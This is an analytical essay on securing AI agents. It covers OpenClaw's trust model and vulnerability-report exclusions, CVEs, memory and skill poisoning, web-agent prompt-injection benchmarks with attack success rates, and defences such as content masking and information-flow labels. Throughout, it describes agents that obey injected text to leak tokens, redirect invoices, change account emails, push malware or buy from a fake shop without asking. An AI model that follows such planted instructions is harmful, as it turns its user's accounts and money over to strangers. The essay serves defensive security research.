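OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers. It can run shell commands, read and write files, fetch web pages, and send messages through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other services. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, and it became Moltbot and then OpenClaw in January 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that it had more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of the last renaming.

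An agent like this easily has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, and OpenClaw's developers don't require users to remove any of them. Their threat model mostly concerns who may give the agent orders.

### One trust boundary per gateway

Each installation has a gateway, a program that receives messages, checks who is connecting and passes requests to the agent. Users can also pair other devices, which the developers call nodes, with the gateway, and the agent can then run commands on them.

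OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary per gateway, containing either a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. People who might attack each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or at least under separate operating-system accounts.

Suppose a company connects an agent to Slack and lets all forty employees message it. Any of them can get the agent to use any of its tools, including tools that reach files they could not open themselves. The OpenClaw developers accept this arrangement if all forty employees belong to the same trust boundary and the agent does only company work. In their May 2026 guidance, they also recommend running the agent on a dedicated machine with no personal accounts.

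OpenClaw's developers treat anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator. They don't treat the model as one, because they assume someone will manipulate it. They tell operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and only then to think about the model. They also advise limiting the damage its mistakes can do. According to the OpenClaw trust page, by default a stranger who messages the agent must first complete a pairing step with an expiring code.

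The NSA's profile for Windows 2000 also assumed cooperative users, but it assumed there were no strangers on the network. OpenClaw's developers do expect strangers, so any way for a stranger to get past the pairing step without approval counts as a vulnerability.

### Four controls that people misread

The developers publish a "trust boundary matrix" to help people assess reports. Each of its nine entries lists a control, what it means and a common misreading of it.

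One entry concerns session keys, which the gateway uses to route messages to the right conversation, not to authorise anyone. Suppose a researcher puts a colleague's session key in a request and reads the colleague's conversation. The researcher gains no new access, because they had to log in to the gateway first, and everyone who logs in there may read every conversation. On a shopping site, the same behaviour would be a serious flaw.

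The gateway authentication entry covers the tokens, passwords and other methods the gateway uses to identify callers. The mistake is to think that every message needs its own signature. The developers don't say why they reject this, but presumably it is because a caller who has logged in remains the same caller for the rest of the connection. A reporter who could insert messages into someone else's connection would have a real finding.

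Prompt and content guardrails make it harder to manipulate the model. A successful prompt injection changes what the agent does but has no effect on whom the gateway lets in, so it doesn't prove that the attacker bypassed authentication, though some reporters argue that it does.

Pairing a node gives the operator remote control of that device, so a report that an operator can run commands on a paired laptop only describes the feature. It would be a vulnerability if a stranger's device could pair itself, or if a command got past the laptop's own rules.

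Two of the other entries cover running scripts in the agent's browser and typing shell commands into the local interface, both of which operators do deliberately. The last three cover automatic pairing and agents' access to each other's conversations, and the developers also close findings about these.

### Reports that the developers close

The developers list ten kinds of report that they normally close without action. The list had eight in May, and they have since added reports about SSH (a standard way to log in to another machine) and reports about agents reading each other's sessions. The reason given below for the local-only gateway is an inference.

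| Report | Reason for closing it |
|---|---|
| Injected text manipulates the model but bypasses no policy, authentication or sandbox | The developers assume that attackers can manipulate the model, and rely on other controls |
| Hostile users share one host or configuration | The developers do not support this and recommend separate gateways |
| An operator can read other operators' conversations | Operators of one gateway share a trust boundary |
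| A gateway that accepts only local connections lacks HSTS, a header that tells browsers to insist on encryption | The traffic does not cross a network |
| The program does not check signatures on certain incoming Discord messages | The program has no code that receives them |
| The details recorded at pairing do not restrict each later command | The gateway's command policy and the node's own approval rules do this |
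| The gateway approves some new nodes over SSH by default | It must first find the device's exact key under the operator's account on that machine |
| A setting approves new nodes from certain network addresses | It is off by default, the operator must list the addresses, and it covers only first-time nodes that request no extra permissions |
| A session key does not check the user's permissions | The key only routes messages |
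| Agents can read and message each other's sessions by default | One gateway is one trust boundary, and operators can narrow the setting |

Several of these reasons are specific enough to test. For example, if the gateway approved a node whose key did not match, the reason for closing the SSH report would no longer apply.

The reason in the last row is weaker. Suppose one person runs two agents on a gateway, one that reads email from strangers and another that handles her taxes. Unless the email agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment, it can read the tax agent's conversations and send it messages. This crosses no trust boundary between people, because there is only one human operator. But the developers also say that the model is not trusted, and a stranger's email could cause the email agent to misuse this access. Operators can prevent this by narrowing the setting, but only if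 they know about it.

### From three exclusions to eighteen

OpenClaw's repository includes a *Security Policy* (2026) with a separate list of exclusions. On 8 February 2026, the policy excluded exposure to the public internet, uses that the documentation recommends against, and "Prompt injection attacks", without giving definitions or exceptions.

By 23 February the OpenClaw developers had added to the list hostile operators who share a gateway, and reports that require write access to trusted local files, including the agent's memory. A day later the list had seven items, including leaked passwords that belong to someone else and slowdowns caused by an operator's own settings.

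In the next version, the OpenClaw developers narrowed the exclusion for prompt injection to "Prompt-injection-only attacks (without a policy/auth/sandbox boundary bypass)". They added that the model is not a trusted principal, meaning it has no authority of its own, and that security depends on authentication, tool policies, sandboxes and approvals.

This may have corrected the wording more than it changed the practice. The version of 23 February already had a list of common false positives that described injection "without a boundary bypass" as out of scope, so it contained both the broad rule and the narrow one. The developers also fixed a flaw in version 2026.2.23 that let injected text get a command past the list of approved commands. OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists prompt injection as a possible route. Going by the version number, the developers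 accepted this finding while the policy still excluded prompt injection outright.

The list reached eleven items in March and eighteen by June. Many of the additions follow the capability test. For example, the OpenClaw developers exclude a malicious plugin that an operator chose to install and an authorised sender using a permitted command. Another addition limits what an approval covers. When an operator approves a command, OpenClaw checks the exact command and sometimes the script file it runs, but not everything the script might load.

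OpenClaw's developers, like the kernel developers, were dealing with many reports from automated scanners and AI tools. They ask reporters to demonstrate the flaw, name the boundary it crosses and propose a fix. They explain on their trust page that requiring a fix is meant to filter out people who don't understand the issue they are reporting. The requirement may also put off researchers who can find a flaw but don't know the code well enough to repair it.

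The trust page also states that "Nothing is out of scope", referring to the parts of the project that the security programme covers, such as the phone apps and the add-on marketplace. It lists prompt injection among the documented risks. The developers therefore regard prompt injection as dangerous even when they don't accept it as a vulnerability report.

### An email that runs a command

The narrower exclusion still depends on how the operator set up the agent. A stranger could send an email that tells the agent to run a command, and the agent could read the email and run it.

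On one machine, the operator has restricted the agent to a list of approved commands, and a parsing error lets the injected command past the list. This is a vulnerability under OpenClaw's policy. On another machine, the operator has kept the default settings. The *Security trust model* says that commands on the host run without approval prompts by default, and the June policy says that the sandbox is off. The injected command therefore bypasses no restriction, and the policy excludes the report.

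In both cases, a stranger who could only send an email can now run commands, so both findings count under the capability test. OpenClaw's developers instead ask whether one of their controls failed. An operator who turns off a control can therefore make the installation less safe while reducing the number of vulnerabilities it can have under their test.

The developers have a good practical reason for their approach. They can fix the parsing error, but nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore injected text. If they accepted every successful injection, they would keep receiving the same unfixable report. They are also open about the risk, telling operators that no setup is "perfectly secure" and recommending stricter settings for agents that read outside content.

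That is a reason not to send the second finding to OpenClaw's developers, but it does not justify leaving the finding out of an audit of the second machine. The auditor works for the operator, who can turn on the sandbox or require approvals. The operator is in a similar position to a distribution that automatically mounts strangers' USB sticks, because the kernel developers will not fix that problem for the distribution.

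The trust page describes a stricter default, in which OpenClaw refuses any command not on the approved list unless the user agrees. The two documents cannot both be right about the same version, so the auditor should also check the settings on the machine itself.

### Notes that the agent writes for itself

OpenClaw keeps long-term notes in MEMORY.md and a folder of similar files. The developers regard these as trusted local operator state because anyone who can edit them has already crossed the trust boundary, so a security report that begins with editing them shows nothing new. This is the same argument as the one about the administrator's configuration file, and it holds for an intruder who has broken into the machine.

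But the agent also writes to its memory. Suppose a stranger with no access to the machine publishes a web page containing an instruction to remember that the user's invoices should go to a new address. The agent reads the page while researching hotels for the user and saves the instruction as a note. A week later, the user asks it to send an invoice, and the agent finds the note and uses the stranger's address.

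It is unclear whether the policy excludes the invoice report. It rules out reports that "require write access" to the memory files, and the stranger had none. But an example it gives of an excluded report involves an attacker who writes malicious content into a memory file that a later search returns, and it doesn't specify how the attacker wrote it. Someone triaging reports quickly could reasonably close the invoice report because of that example.

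In January, Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* reported that OpenClaw stored web text, user commands and add-on output in memory in the same way, without recording how far to trust each one or setting an expiry date. If so, neither the agent nor an auditor can tell from a stored note whether it came from the user or a stranger.

A saved note may be more dangerous than the web page it came from because it survives into later sessions. An agent's memory leaves the same gap in Meta's rule. The developers could argue that the note adds no danger, since they already assume that outside text can manipulate the model, but this doesn't address its survival into later sessions.

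The policy already contains wording that would help. It excludes several reports that depend on symbolic links, files that point to other files, if the links were already in a trusted folder. For these, however, it makes an exception if the reporter shows "an untrusted path that can create/control that state". The memory exclusion has no such exception, although the hotel page is exactly that sort of path. (Another version of the exception requires a separate boundary bypass, which would not help here because the agent is allowed to write notes.)

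The developers treat configuration differently. They accepted a high-severity finding that the agent could change protected settings of its own gateway. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), they did so because the model is not trusted and the check on its changes is a boundary between model and operator. Since version 2026.4.23, the agent may change only a few settings, such as which model it uses, and the gateway rejects changes to any others.

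Memory files and configuration files are both trusted operator state, and the agent can write to both. The developers protect only the configuration files from the agent, partly because it needs to save notes to have a memory but can work without rewriting its own permissions. However, if the agent has to write the notes, not all of them can deserve the trust that the developers give to an operator's own files.

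### A link that gave away the token

The best-known flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, allowed an attacker to take over a machine after its user clicked one link. Operators control the gateway through a browser page that stores their authentication token. The page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address without confirmation, and sent the token. An attacker could put their own server's address in a link and collect the token, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains.

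Many gateways accept connections only from their own machine, as the developers recommend. This did not prevent the attack, because the victim's browser was running on that machine and connected to the attacker's server. According to MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation that catalogues attacks, researchers then reached the local gateway through cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another program. With the operator's token, they could turn off the confirmation step, leave the sandbox and run commands on the machine.

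The first mistake was to trust an address that anyone could write into a link, though the flaw is sometimes attributed to trust in local connections. A local connection shows which machine sent a request, but not who caused the machine to send it.

The developers rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and fixed it in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). It is clearly a vulnerability under their threat model, since a stranger without a token gained an operator's power. It also shows the drawback of relying on a single boundary, because an attacker who had the token could do anything through the gateway that the operator could.

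The developers do enforce some limits between operators. NVD's *CVE-2026-28473* records a flaw in versions before 2026.2.2 that let a client with permission to send messages also approve commands, which was supposed to require a separate permission. This should not matter if everyone who logs in is fully trusted. The developers now describe operators' roles as guardrails for colleagues, not as protection from hostile users, but they do not explain which bypasses of a guardrail count as vulnerabilities, so an auditor who finds another bypass would have to ask them.

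### What 470 advisories contain

Suwansathit and colleagues examined 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. An early snapshot from February covered 190. They sorted the advisories by the part of the system where the flaw occurred and by the stage of an attack at which someone could use it. For some, they also compared the code before and after the fix to find out what the developers had wrongly assumed.

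| Where the flaw occurred | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming messages from chat services | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for approving commands | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Calls to tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox containers | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
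| Host operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |

Only 11 advisories concern the model's context, where prompt injection takes place. Researchers had little reason to report prompt injection, because the developers' policy excluded it outright for part of the period and afterwards excluded injection that bypassed no other control. The low count therefore doesn't show that prompt injection is rare. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026), an outside analysis that uses different rules, rates prompt injection through chat messages as critical, along with the misuse of tools that can follow from it.

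The counts for other parts of the system are more informative, because the developers did want those reports. About half of the advisories concern the gateway and the chat services, where OpenClaw distinguishes trusted operators from strangers. Of the 35 chat advisories in the February snapshot, 13 involved lists of approved senders that relied on names people could change. For example, if an operator approved "alice" on Nextcloud Talk, meaning one particular account, anyone else on that chat service could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders.

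The threat model was sound on this point, but the code did not implement it. The developers fixed the Nextcloud flaw by comparing only the permanent account identifier. Operators can still turn on name matching for some other services, including Discord and Google Chat, with a setting whose name contains "dangerously". The policy excludes reports that show only that such a setting weakens security.

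Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of the flaws to what they call a closed-world assumption. Developers wrote each component as if its inputs came from a limited set of cooperative sources. The rules for approving commands, for example, relied on a command's text to identify it. Some programs contain many smaller tools, so an operator who permanently approved such a program for a single task could unknowingly approve any command run through it.

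The assumption also made flaws in different components more serious when combined. The agent's tools accepted a gateway address, so a manipulated agent could connect to an attacker's server and hand over the token, much as the browser page did. The attacker could then use the token to run a command meant for nodes and rewrite the list of approved commands. Injected text alone would be outside the policy, but here it would start an attack that broke two of the developers' boundaries.

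### Instructions from other people's files

OpenClaw users can install skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that teach the agent a new task. OpenClaw adds a skill's instructions to the model's context at the start of a session. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw did not distinguish these instructions from the operator's own, even though a stranger may have published the skill.

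One reported skill claimed to fetch financial data. Its instructions required users to install another program first, which was malware. The agent passed this on to the user as if it were ordinary setup advice. The skill never had to get past the rules for approving commands, because the user was supposed to run the program.

The developers reply that installing a plugin gives it the same trust as any other code on the machine, and they tell operators to treat skill folders as trusted code too. The Node.js maintainers take the same view of packages. This position is consistent, but it relies on the operator to judge a skill before installing it. Suwansathit and colleagues propose that OpenClaw's marketplace review and sign skills, and that OpenClaw label outside instructions for the model. OpenClaw's trust page lists integrity checks for skills as a goal.

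Quoted messages pose a similar problem. An operator can limit who may give the agent orders, but by default the agent also sees earlier messages and quoted replies from unapproved senders. The developers do not count this as a vulnerability unless the reporter shows that it bypasses a boundary. They offer a setting that removes text from these senders. It addresses the forwarded-message problem in Meta's email example but also hides part of the conversation from the agent.

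OpenClaw agents can send messages to each other, and OpenClaw used to store these messages as if a user had typed them. A stranger who manipulated one agent could therefore use it to give another agent orders in the user's name. The developers accepted this as a vulnerability. OpenClaw now marks each message as coming from another session, warns the model of this, and leaves these messages out when it builds memories from a conversation.

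Suwansathit and colleagues want OpenClaw to attach a similar mark to everything that enters the context, including skills, web pages and tool output. The gateway could then consider whose text prompted an action when deciding whether to allow it. If the mark stayed with the text when the agent saved a note, the note about invoices would still carry the hotel page's mark a week later.

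## Web agents: which parts of a page an attacker can write

Labelling each part of a web page by its source is hard because a site's own buttons sit beside text from reviewers, sellers and advertisers. A web agent, which clicks and types in a browser for its user, has to look at this mixture before it can act. Researchers who test attacks on these agents therefore have to decide which parts of the page the attacker wrote. In many early tests, the attacker controlled the whole page.

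In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) objected to tests in which a hijacked agent types a card number into a shop's checkout form that the attacker controls. Such a test reveals no new danger, because someone who controls the form can collect customers' card numbers without hijacking an agent. This argument applies the capability test to a benchmark instead of a bug report. The paper also criticises tests in which coloured text appears on an honest site with no explanation of how an attacker could put it there, and tests that count an attack as successful if the agent prints a harmless phrase. The abstract of the published version complains of tests that give the attacker "too much power".

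### An attacker who can only post

WASP runs on working copies of two sites: GitLab, where programmers store code and discuss problems with it, and a forum modelled on Reddit. On GitLab, the attacker can open an issue (a report of a problem) and post comments, but cannot change the page's layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's comments. On the forum, the attacker can write posts and comments.

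The attacker has 21 goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on the forum, and the researchers checked that each was achievable. The goals include deleting the user's project and adding a key that gives the attacker access to it. In one successful attack, a user asked an agent to upvote a forum post. The post sent the agent to the user's account settings, where it changed the user's email address to the attacker's. This passes the capability test, because someone who can only post on a forum cannot change another person's settings. A few of the other forum goals add less to what the attacker can do. For example, an attacker can already write an insulting comment, so hijacking the agent only puts the user's name on it.

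Evtimov and colleagues combined each of the attacker's goals with two easy user requests, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue, and two ways of delivering the attacker's instruction, in plain text and inside a link's address. This made 84 cases. A language model judged whether the agent had turned from the user's task to the attacker's, and a program checked the site afterwards to see whether the attacker had achieved the goal.

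In the spring of 2025, agents built on five models began following the injected instruction in 16 to 86% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in only 0 to 17%. Hijacked agents often clicked on something irrelevant or returned to the user's request. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security through incompetence" and warned that it might not last. OpenAI's o1, a more capable model than most of the others in the test, had the highest rates of both following the instruction and completing the attacker's goal.

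The attacker in these results could write in few places but knew the user's exact request and mentioned it in the injected text. A stranger who posts an issue would usually have to guess that request. Without this knowledge, the attacker got an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 to begin following the instruction in 32% of cases, down from 50%.

### Weak attacks in a realistic place

A benchmark can limit attackers to the right parts of a page and still underestimate them if its attacks are poorly written. Later researchers have mostly kept WASP's limits on access but criticised its attacks, which people wrote by hand from fixed templates. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes a system that automatically finds places for an injection and adapts the wording. Its attacks achieved their goals 86.7% of the time, compared with 20% for WASP's template, though the comparison is inexact because the set-ups differ.

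Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, also thought WASP's fixed attacks were too limited. They tested their sandbox on an agent that obeyed the attacker completely, without needing to be persuaded. The sandbox checks each of the browser's requests to a site against a policy, which might allow the agent to comment on issues but not to add access keys. The sandbox blocked all 12 GitLab attacks.

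The original attacks succeed even less often against newer models. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) ran 42 of them against an undefended agent using GPT-5.4 mini, and one succeeded. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two browser agents. The one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 never began to follow an injection on GitLab but did in 25% of the forum cases. The one using DeepSeek-V4-Flash began to in about half the cases on each site. Neither completed an attacker's goal. A low score on WASP is now evidence that an agent resists these particular posts, but not that it would resist whatever else an attacker could post.

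### Masking what the owner cannot vouch for

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also limits where the attacker can write, but not how skilled the attacker is. It treats content as untrusted if the site's owner cannot vouch for it. This includes comments, reviews and material the owner fetches from elsewhere, such as another company's listings. A hotel's description of itself on Booking.com is untrusted because the hotel wrote it, but the site's search button is trusted.

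Suppose a programmer asks an agent to read a new GitLab issue and reply "we are on it" if it mentions lost data, or promise an answer on Monday if it doesn't. Nikolić and colleagues used a task much like this in their tests.

1. The site's owner marks the elements of the page that hold other people's content, here the issue's title, description and comments.
2. When the page loads, a script hides these elements and puts a numbered placeholder where each one was. It also masks marked content that appears later. The agent still sees the menus, the layout and the reply box.
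3. The agent sends a question about one placeholder to a second, isolated model, such as "Does this issue mention lost data?" It also specifies the type of answer: true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or a choice from a list of up to ten options.
4. The isolated model reads the hidden text and answers. The software passes the answer to the agent only if it fits the type, and never passes on the model's reasoning.

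If a stranger has written instructions in the issue, the isolated model reads them but can return only "true" or "false". The agent may ask at most five questions about each element, which makes it harder to spell out hidden text letter by letter. The restricted answer is a form of endorsement. Because the stranger's words never enter the agent's context, the rest of the session does not need an untrusted label.

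Nikolić and colleagues assume that the attacker can choose every word and image in the masked regions and fully controls the output of any model that reads them. An auditor therefore only needs to check whether an injection can reach the agent, not how persuasive it is. But the assumption applies only to the masked regions. If it covered the whole page, the software would also have to mask the menus and the reply box, leaving the agent nothing to work with.

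The attacker can still supply wrong answers. In the GitLab example, a hostile issue could make the agent send the wrong reply, which is a nuisance. The attack could do more harm when a user asks the agent to add a colleague to a project. The agent searches for the colleague's username and asks the isolated model whether each hidden result is the right one. An attacker who has registered a similar name may be able to make the model answer "true", and the agent then gives the attacker access to the project. This is harder than posting an ordinary injection because the attacker has to anticipate both the request and the search. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the results at once and treating two positive answers as a sign of tampering.

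Reviews are less exposed to this problem because the isolated model reads each one separately. A hostile review can falsify its own rating but cannot change how the model reads the others. An attacker would need to write a large share of the reviews to shift the average much, just as they would on a site that only people read.

### What masking costs

Nikolić and colleagues built ten small websites, including a bank, a shop and a forum, and gave agents 100 tasks on them. Half of the tasks required information from untrusted content. In both halves, the agent completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, with each of three models. Masking raised the median cost per task to between 1.05 and 1.84 times the cost without it. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to the agent having less clutter to process.

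They also marked up a real copy of GitLab and tried 41 kinds of task. Agents still completed most of them, but some questions, such as who has contributed most to a project, have no answer that fits a restricted type. For these, the agent could request free text from the isolated model, subject to the user's approval. With this option, it did as well as an undefended agent. The user sees the question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, which is more than many approval requests show. The security of this step still depends on the user reading carefully, and most of the developers in Anthropic's study of permission requests let a dangerous command through.

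Marking a site seems to take a modest amount of work. GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit each needed 15 to 30 selectors. A selector is a pattern that matches every element of one kind, such as all comments, so nobody has to mark them individually.

In an outside test by Chow and colleagues, the masked agent completed 75.3% of 154 GitLab tasks, while an ordinary browser agent completed 64.9%. The masked agent took an average of 469 seconds and $4.01 per task, compared with 60 seconds and $0.16 for the ordinary agent. This gap is far wider than the one Nikolić and colleagues measured, but the agents differed in more than masking, since the masked one could take 120 steps and the ordinary one only 30. Chow and colleagues' own system, Baya, completed 92.9% of the tasks. Baya writes a program for the whole task before it sees any content from the live site, so a stranger's text cannot add new steps,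 but somebody first has to prepare a description of everything the site can do.

To test security, Nikolić and colleagues strengthened WASP's 12 GitLab attacks. They chose a task that forced the agent to read the hostile issue, gave the issues plausible titles, and had a model revise the attacks that failed. These attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4, 8% when the agent's prompt warned about injections, and never against the agent with masking.

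The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the attacks also failed against the undefended agent. Chow and colleagues recorded no successful attacks against masking in 48 WASP cases, but none of those attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using the same main model either. The design of masking is a better reason to trust it, because an agent can't follow an instruction it never receives, though this holds only if the marks are correct.

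### Drawing the line on an unmarked site

Most site owners have not marked their pages. For these sites, Nikolić and colleagues have a language model propose the selectors and then check twice for any it has missed. An attacker could try to manipulate this model too, so software first replaces all the text on the page with a note of its length and removes image names and revealing links. The model receives only the remaining structure, including the names that developers give to parts of a page, such as "review-card".

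The researchers compared the model's choices with their own, counting kinds of element instead of individual elements. Each row below divides up all the kinds that the researchers or the model marked.

| Site | Both marked it | Only the model marked it | Only the researchers marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

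If the model marks too much of a page, the agent has to ask extra questions about harmless content, whereas marking too little lets strangers' text reach the agent directly. On GitLab, the model missed about one in ten of the element types the researchers had marked.

To measure the effect of one such miss, Nikolić and colleagues left the issue description, where WASP's attacker writes, unmasked. The attack success rate rose from zero to 6%. They note that this is still below the 8% for the agent with a warning in its prompt, and suggest that the masked agent's own warnings about hostile content may have helped. With only 12 attacks and wide margins of error, the difference between 6% and 8% means little. One wrong label on a field the attacker can write to leaves the user relying on the model's judgement again.

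Villa and Tan also infer which content comes from outside, but they divide it into three groups: ordinary users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external parties such as advertisers. Their system, Prismata, removes any outside content the task does not need and makes the rest read-only. An agent cancelling a subscription needs none of the three, while one choosing a product may read reviews but not click on anything in them.

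Prismata examines only a button and the elements that enclose it when deciding whether the agent may use the button, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page cannot affect the decision. In a sample of more than 5,000 pages, Villa and Tan found 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, only 1.2% of which enclosed something an agent could click or fill in. In most of those cases, a heading or a developer's label came before the untrusted text and signalled it. These results are encouraging for ordinary pages, but language models did the counting, and Villa and Tan limit their claims to benign sites.

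### When the owner is the attacker

Masking depends on the site owner not putting hostile text in the trusted parts of the page. Nikolić and colleagues argue that every guarantee has to start from something trusted, and that visiting a malicious site is unsafe whatever the agent does. They add that half of internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with good reasons to protect their own pages. A browser could apply masking to a list of trusted sites and use less certain defences elsewhere.

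The checkout argument, which seems to support them, covers only what the owner could obtain without the agent. A shop's owner receives the card numbers that customers type but can't read their email. In the Comet audit, Trail of Bits controlled only a web page and got the assistant to send it the user's Gmail messages. A malicious owner can therefore gain a good deal by hijacking an agent that has access to something beyond the owner's site. A test that gives the attacker control of the whole page is reasonable if it measures this kind of gain.

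*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests such an attacker. The attacker copies a genuine page, adds a prompt to log in, and controls the login page that follows. The user's task does not require a login, and the attacker does not know the task. On average across models, the agent submitted sensitive information 86% of the time. The attacker did not have this information before, so the attack passes the capability test. Masking would not help, because the attacker owns the copied page and would not mark the prompt as untrusted. A list of trusted sites should catch the copy, because the copy cannot use the genuine site's address.

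A dishonest site owner can sometimes take a user's money without hijacking the agent. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking the user. This illustrates the checkout argument, since the fake shop needed only an ordinary form. An auditor could fairly leave this case out when assessing a prompt-injection defence, but not when assessing the whole agent, because the user loses the money whether or not the agent was hijacked.

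Attackers in Meng and colleagues' threat model can be either strangers who post reviews or issues on trusted sites or owners of sites that a user might visit by mistake. Their sandbox can cover both because it limits what the agent may do on each site, regardless of whose text prompted the action. It relies on honest site owners to describe what each request on their sites does.

### Pages with many authors

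Even an honest site owner may not know everything on the page, because many sites load scripts from advertisers, payment companies and other outside firms. These scripts can add their own buttons and text, which the browser treats as part of the site.

Iqbal recorded which script created or changed each element on the front pages of 1,270 popular sites. On an average page, 22.7% of the elements were attributable to outside parties, but browser records alone identified only 10% as such. The browser records missed 58.7% of the outside elements, and 86% of the pages had at least one missed element. Some of the missed elements were links and text fields that an agent could use.

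Iqbal argues that owners cannot reliably mark this content, because they neither control nor always know what outside scripts write. He gives the example of a site that compares insurance quotes. One insurer's honest script displays its quote along with promotional text from brokers, and a dishonest broker adds a note telling AI assistants to choose that insurer. The note is clearly untrusted under the rule that Nikolić and colleagues use, since the site's owner cannot vouch for it, but the owner has to know that it might appear in order to mark it. Masking treats unmarked content as trusted, just as Node.js does with any source of input that its maintainers have not listed. A careful owner could mark the whole area that the insurer's script fills, but this would also hide the quotes that the user came to compare.

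In another of Iqbal's examples, again on the checkout page, a shop displays a payment company's card form inside a frame, a separate page that the browser keeps apart from the rest. The payment company receives the card number but cannot see what is in the customer's basket. If it adds a hidden field asking for the names of the items, an agent that reads the whole page may fill it in. That would count as a finding because the company would learn something new, while tricking the agent into typing the card number would not, because the company already receives it.

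Iqbal's own system, INTACT, shows the model one element at a time and asks the user before acting on anything from an outside party. He tested it on 1,091 pages with a model he told to obey injected instructions. The attacks got as far as a consent request 12.8% of the time, while they succeeded 73.1% of the time against an agent that planned from the whole page. On ordinary tasks, INTACT would have interrupted the user in about one case in ten.

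But INTACT's labels would miss WASP's attacker, because recording which company's script delivered a piece of text does not establish who wrote it. Iqbal also assumes an honest site owner and trusts whatever the site's own server delivers, which on GitLab would include an issue written by a stranger. Showing the model one element at a time would still stop the issue from directing a click elsewhere on the page, but the request for consent would not appear, because the issue would not be labelled as outside text.

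### Owners and users as separate attackers

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tests that give the attacker control of a whole page, and sorts attacks by whether the attacker owns the site or only uses it. An owner can add pop-ups, insert hidden elements and change the page's appearance down to individual pixels. A malicious user can upload an image or post text. The table lists the six attacks the paper covers, with the highest success rate it reports for each.

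| Attack | Attacker | What the attacker changes | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VWA-Adv | User | A product image | 67% |
| WASP | User | Posts and issues | 97.6% |
| EIA | Owner | Barely visible page elements | 70% |
| Pop-up | Owner | Pop-ups | 86% |
| WebInject | Owner | The page's pixels | 99.9% |
| VPI | Unclear | Pop-ups, emails and messages | 100% |

The last column is a poor guide to which attacker is more dangerous. WASP's 97.6% is the share of cases in which o1 began to follow instructions hidden in links, but o1 completed the attacker's goal in only 9.5% of them. WebInject's attacker, unlike WASP's, also has access to the model's internal parameters.

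Liu and colleagues class VPI in one place as an attack by a site's user and in another as an attack by its owner. The confusion is understandable, because anyone can send an email but only someone who controls part of a page can create a pop-up on it. Pop-ups are also hard to classify. Liu and colleagues attribute them to the owner, whereas Villa and Tan model them as advertisements from an outside company. An advertiser can do more than a commenter but less than the owner, so an auditor has to find out what a particular site lets its advertisers do.

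Liu and colleagues also tested 12 detectors that look for signs of an attack in text or images. The detectors largely missed attacks that contained no explicit instruction or that changed an image imperceptibly. Deciding which parts of a page to trust by who can write to them does not depend on spotting such attacks.

A company whose agent visits only GitLab could exclude attacks that require owning the site if it trusts GitLab's operators to be honest and to keep intruders out. The second condition matters because Liu and colleagues treat anyone who breaks into a site as having the owner's powers. An agent that shops across the open web will eventually visit a site with a dishonest owner, so its threat model should include both attackers who own the site and attackers who don't, with a separate list of what each can write.

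## Information-flow labels: how one untrusted input comes to mark a whole session

Masking part of a web page keeps a stranger's text out of an agent's context. When an agent has to read such text, its developer needs to know which later steps the text could have affected. Information-flow control tracks this by attaching a label to each piece of data, passing the label on to whatever the agent makes from that data, and checking labels before a protected action.

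A developer may label only a few inputs untrusted and find, some steps later, that nearly everything in the session carries the label. Security researchers call this label creep.

### Combining labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether an untrusted party could have written the data, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. Combined data takes the more restrictive label of each kind. Computer scientists call this operation a join and write it ⊔:

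trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

public ⊔ secret = secret

An agent's summary of a colleague's report together with a stranger's email is untrusted, and its summary of a press release together with the payroll file is secret. A session that reads both the stranger's email and the payroll file carries both restrictions, even if the file is trustworthy and the email contains no secrets.

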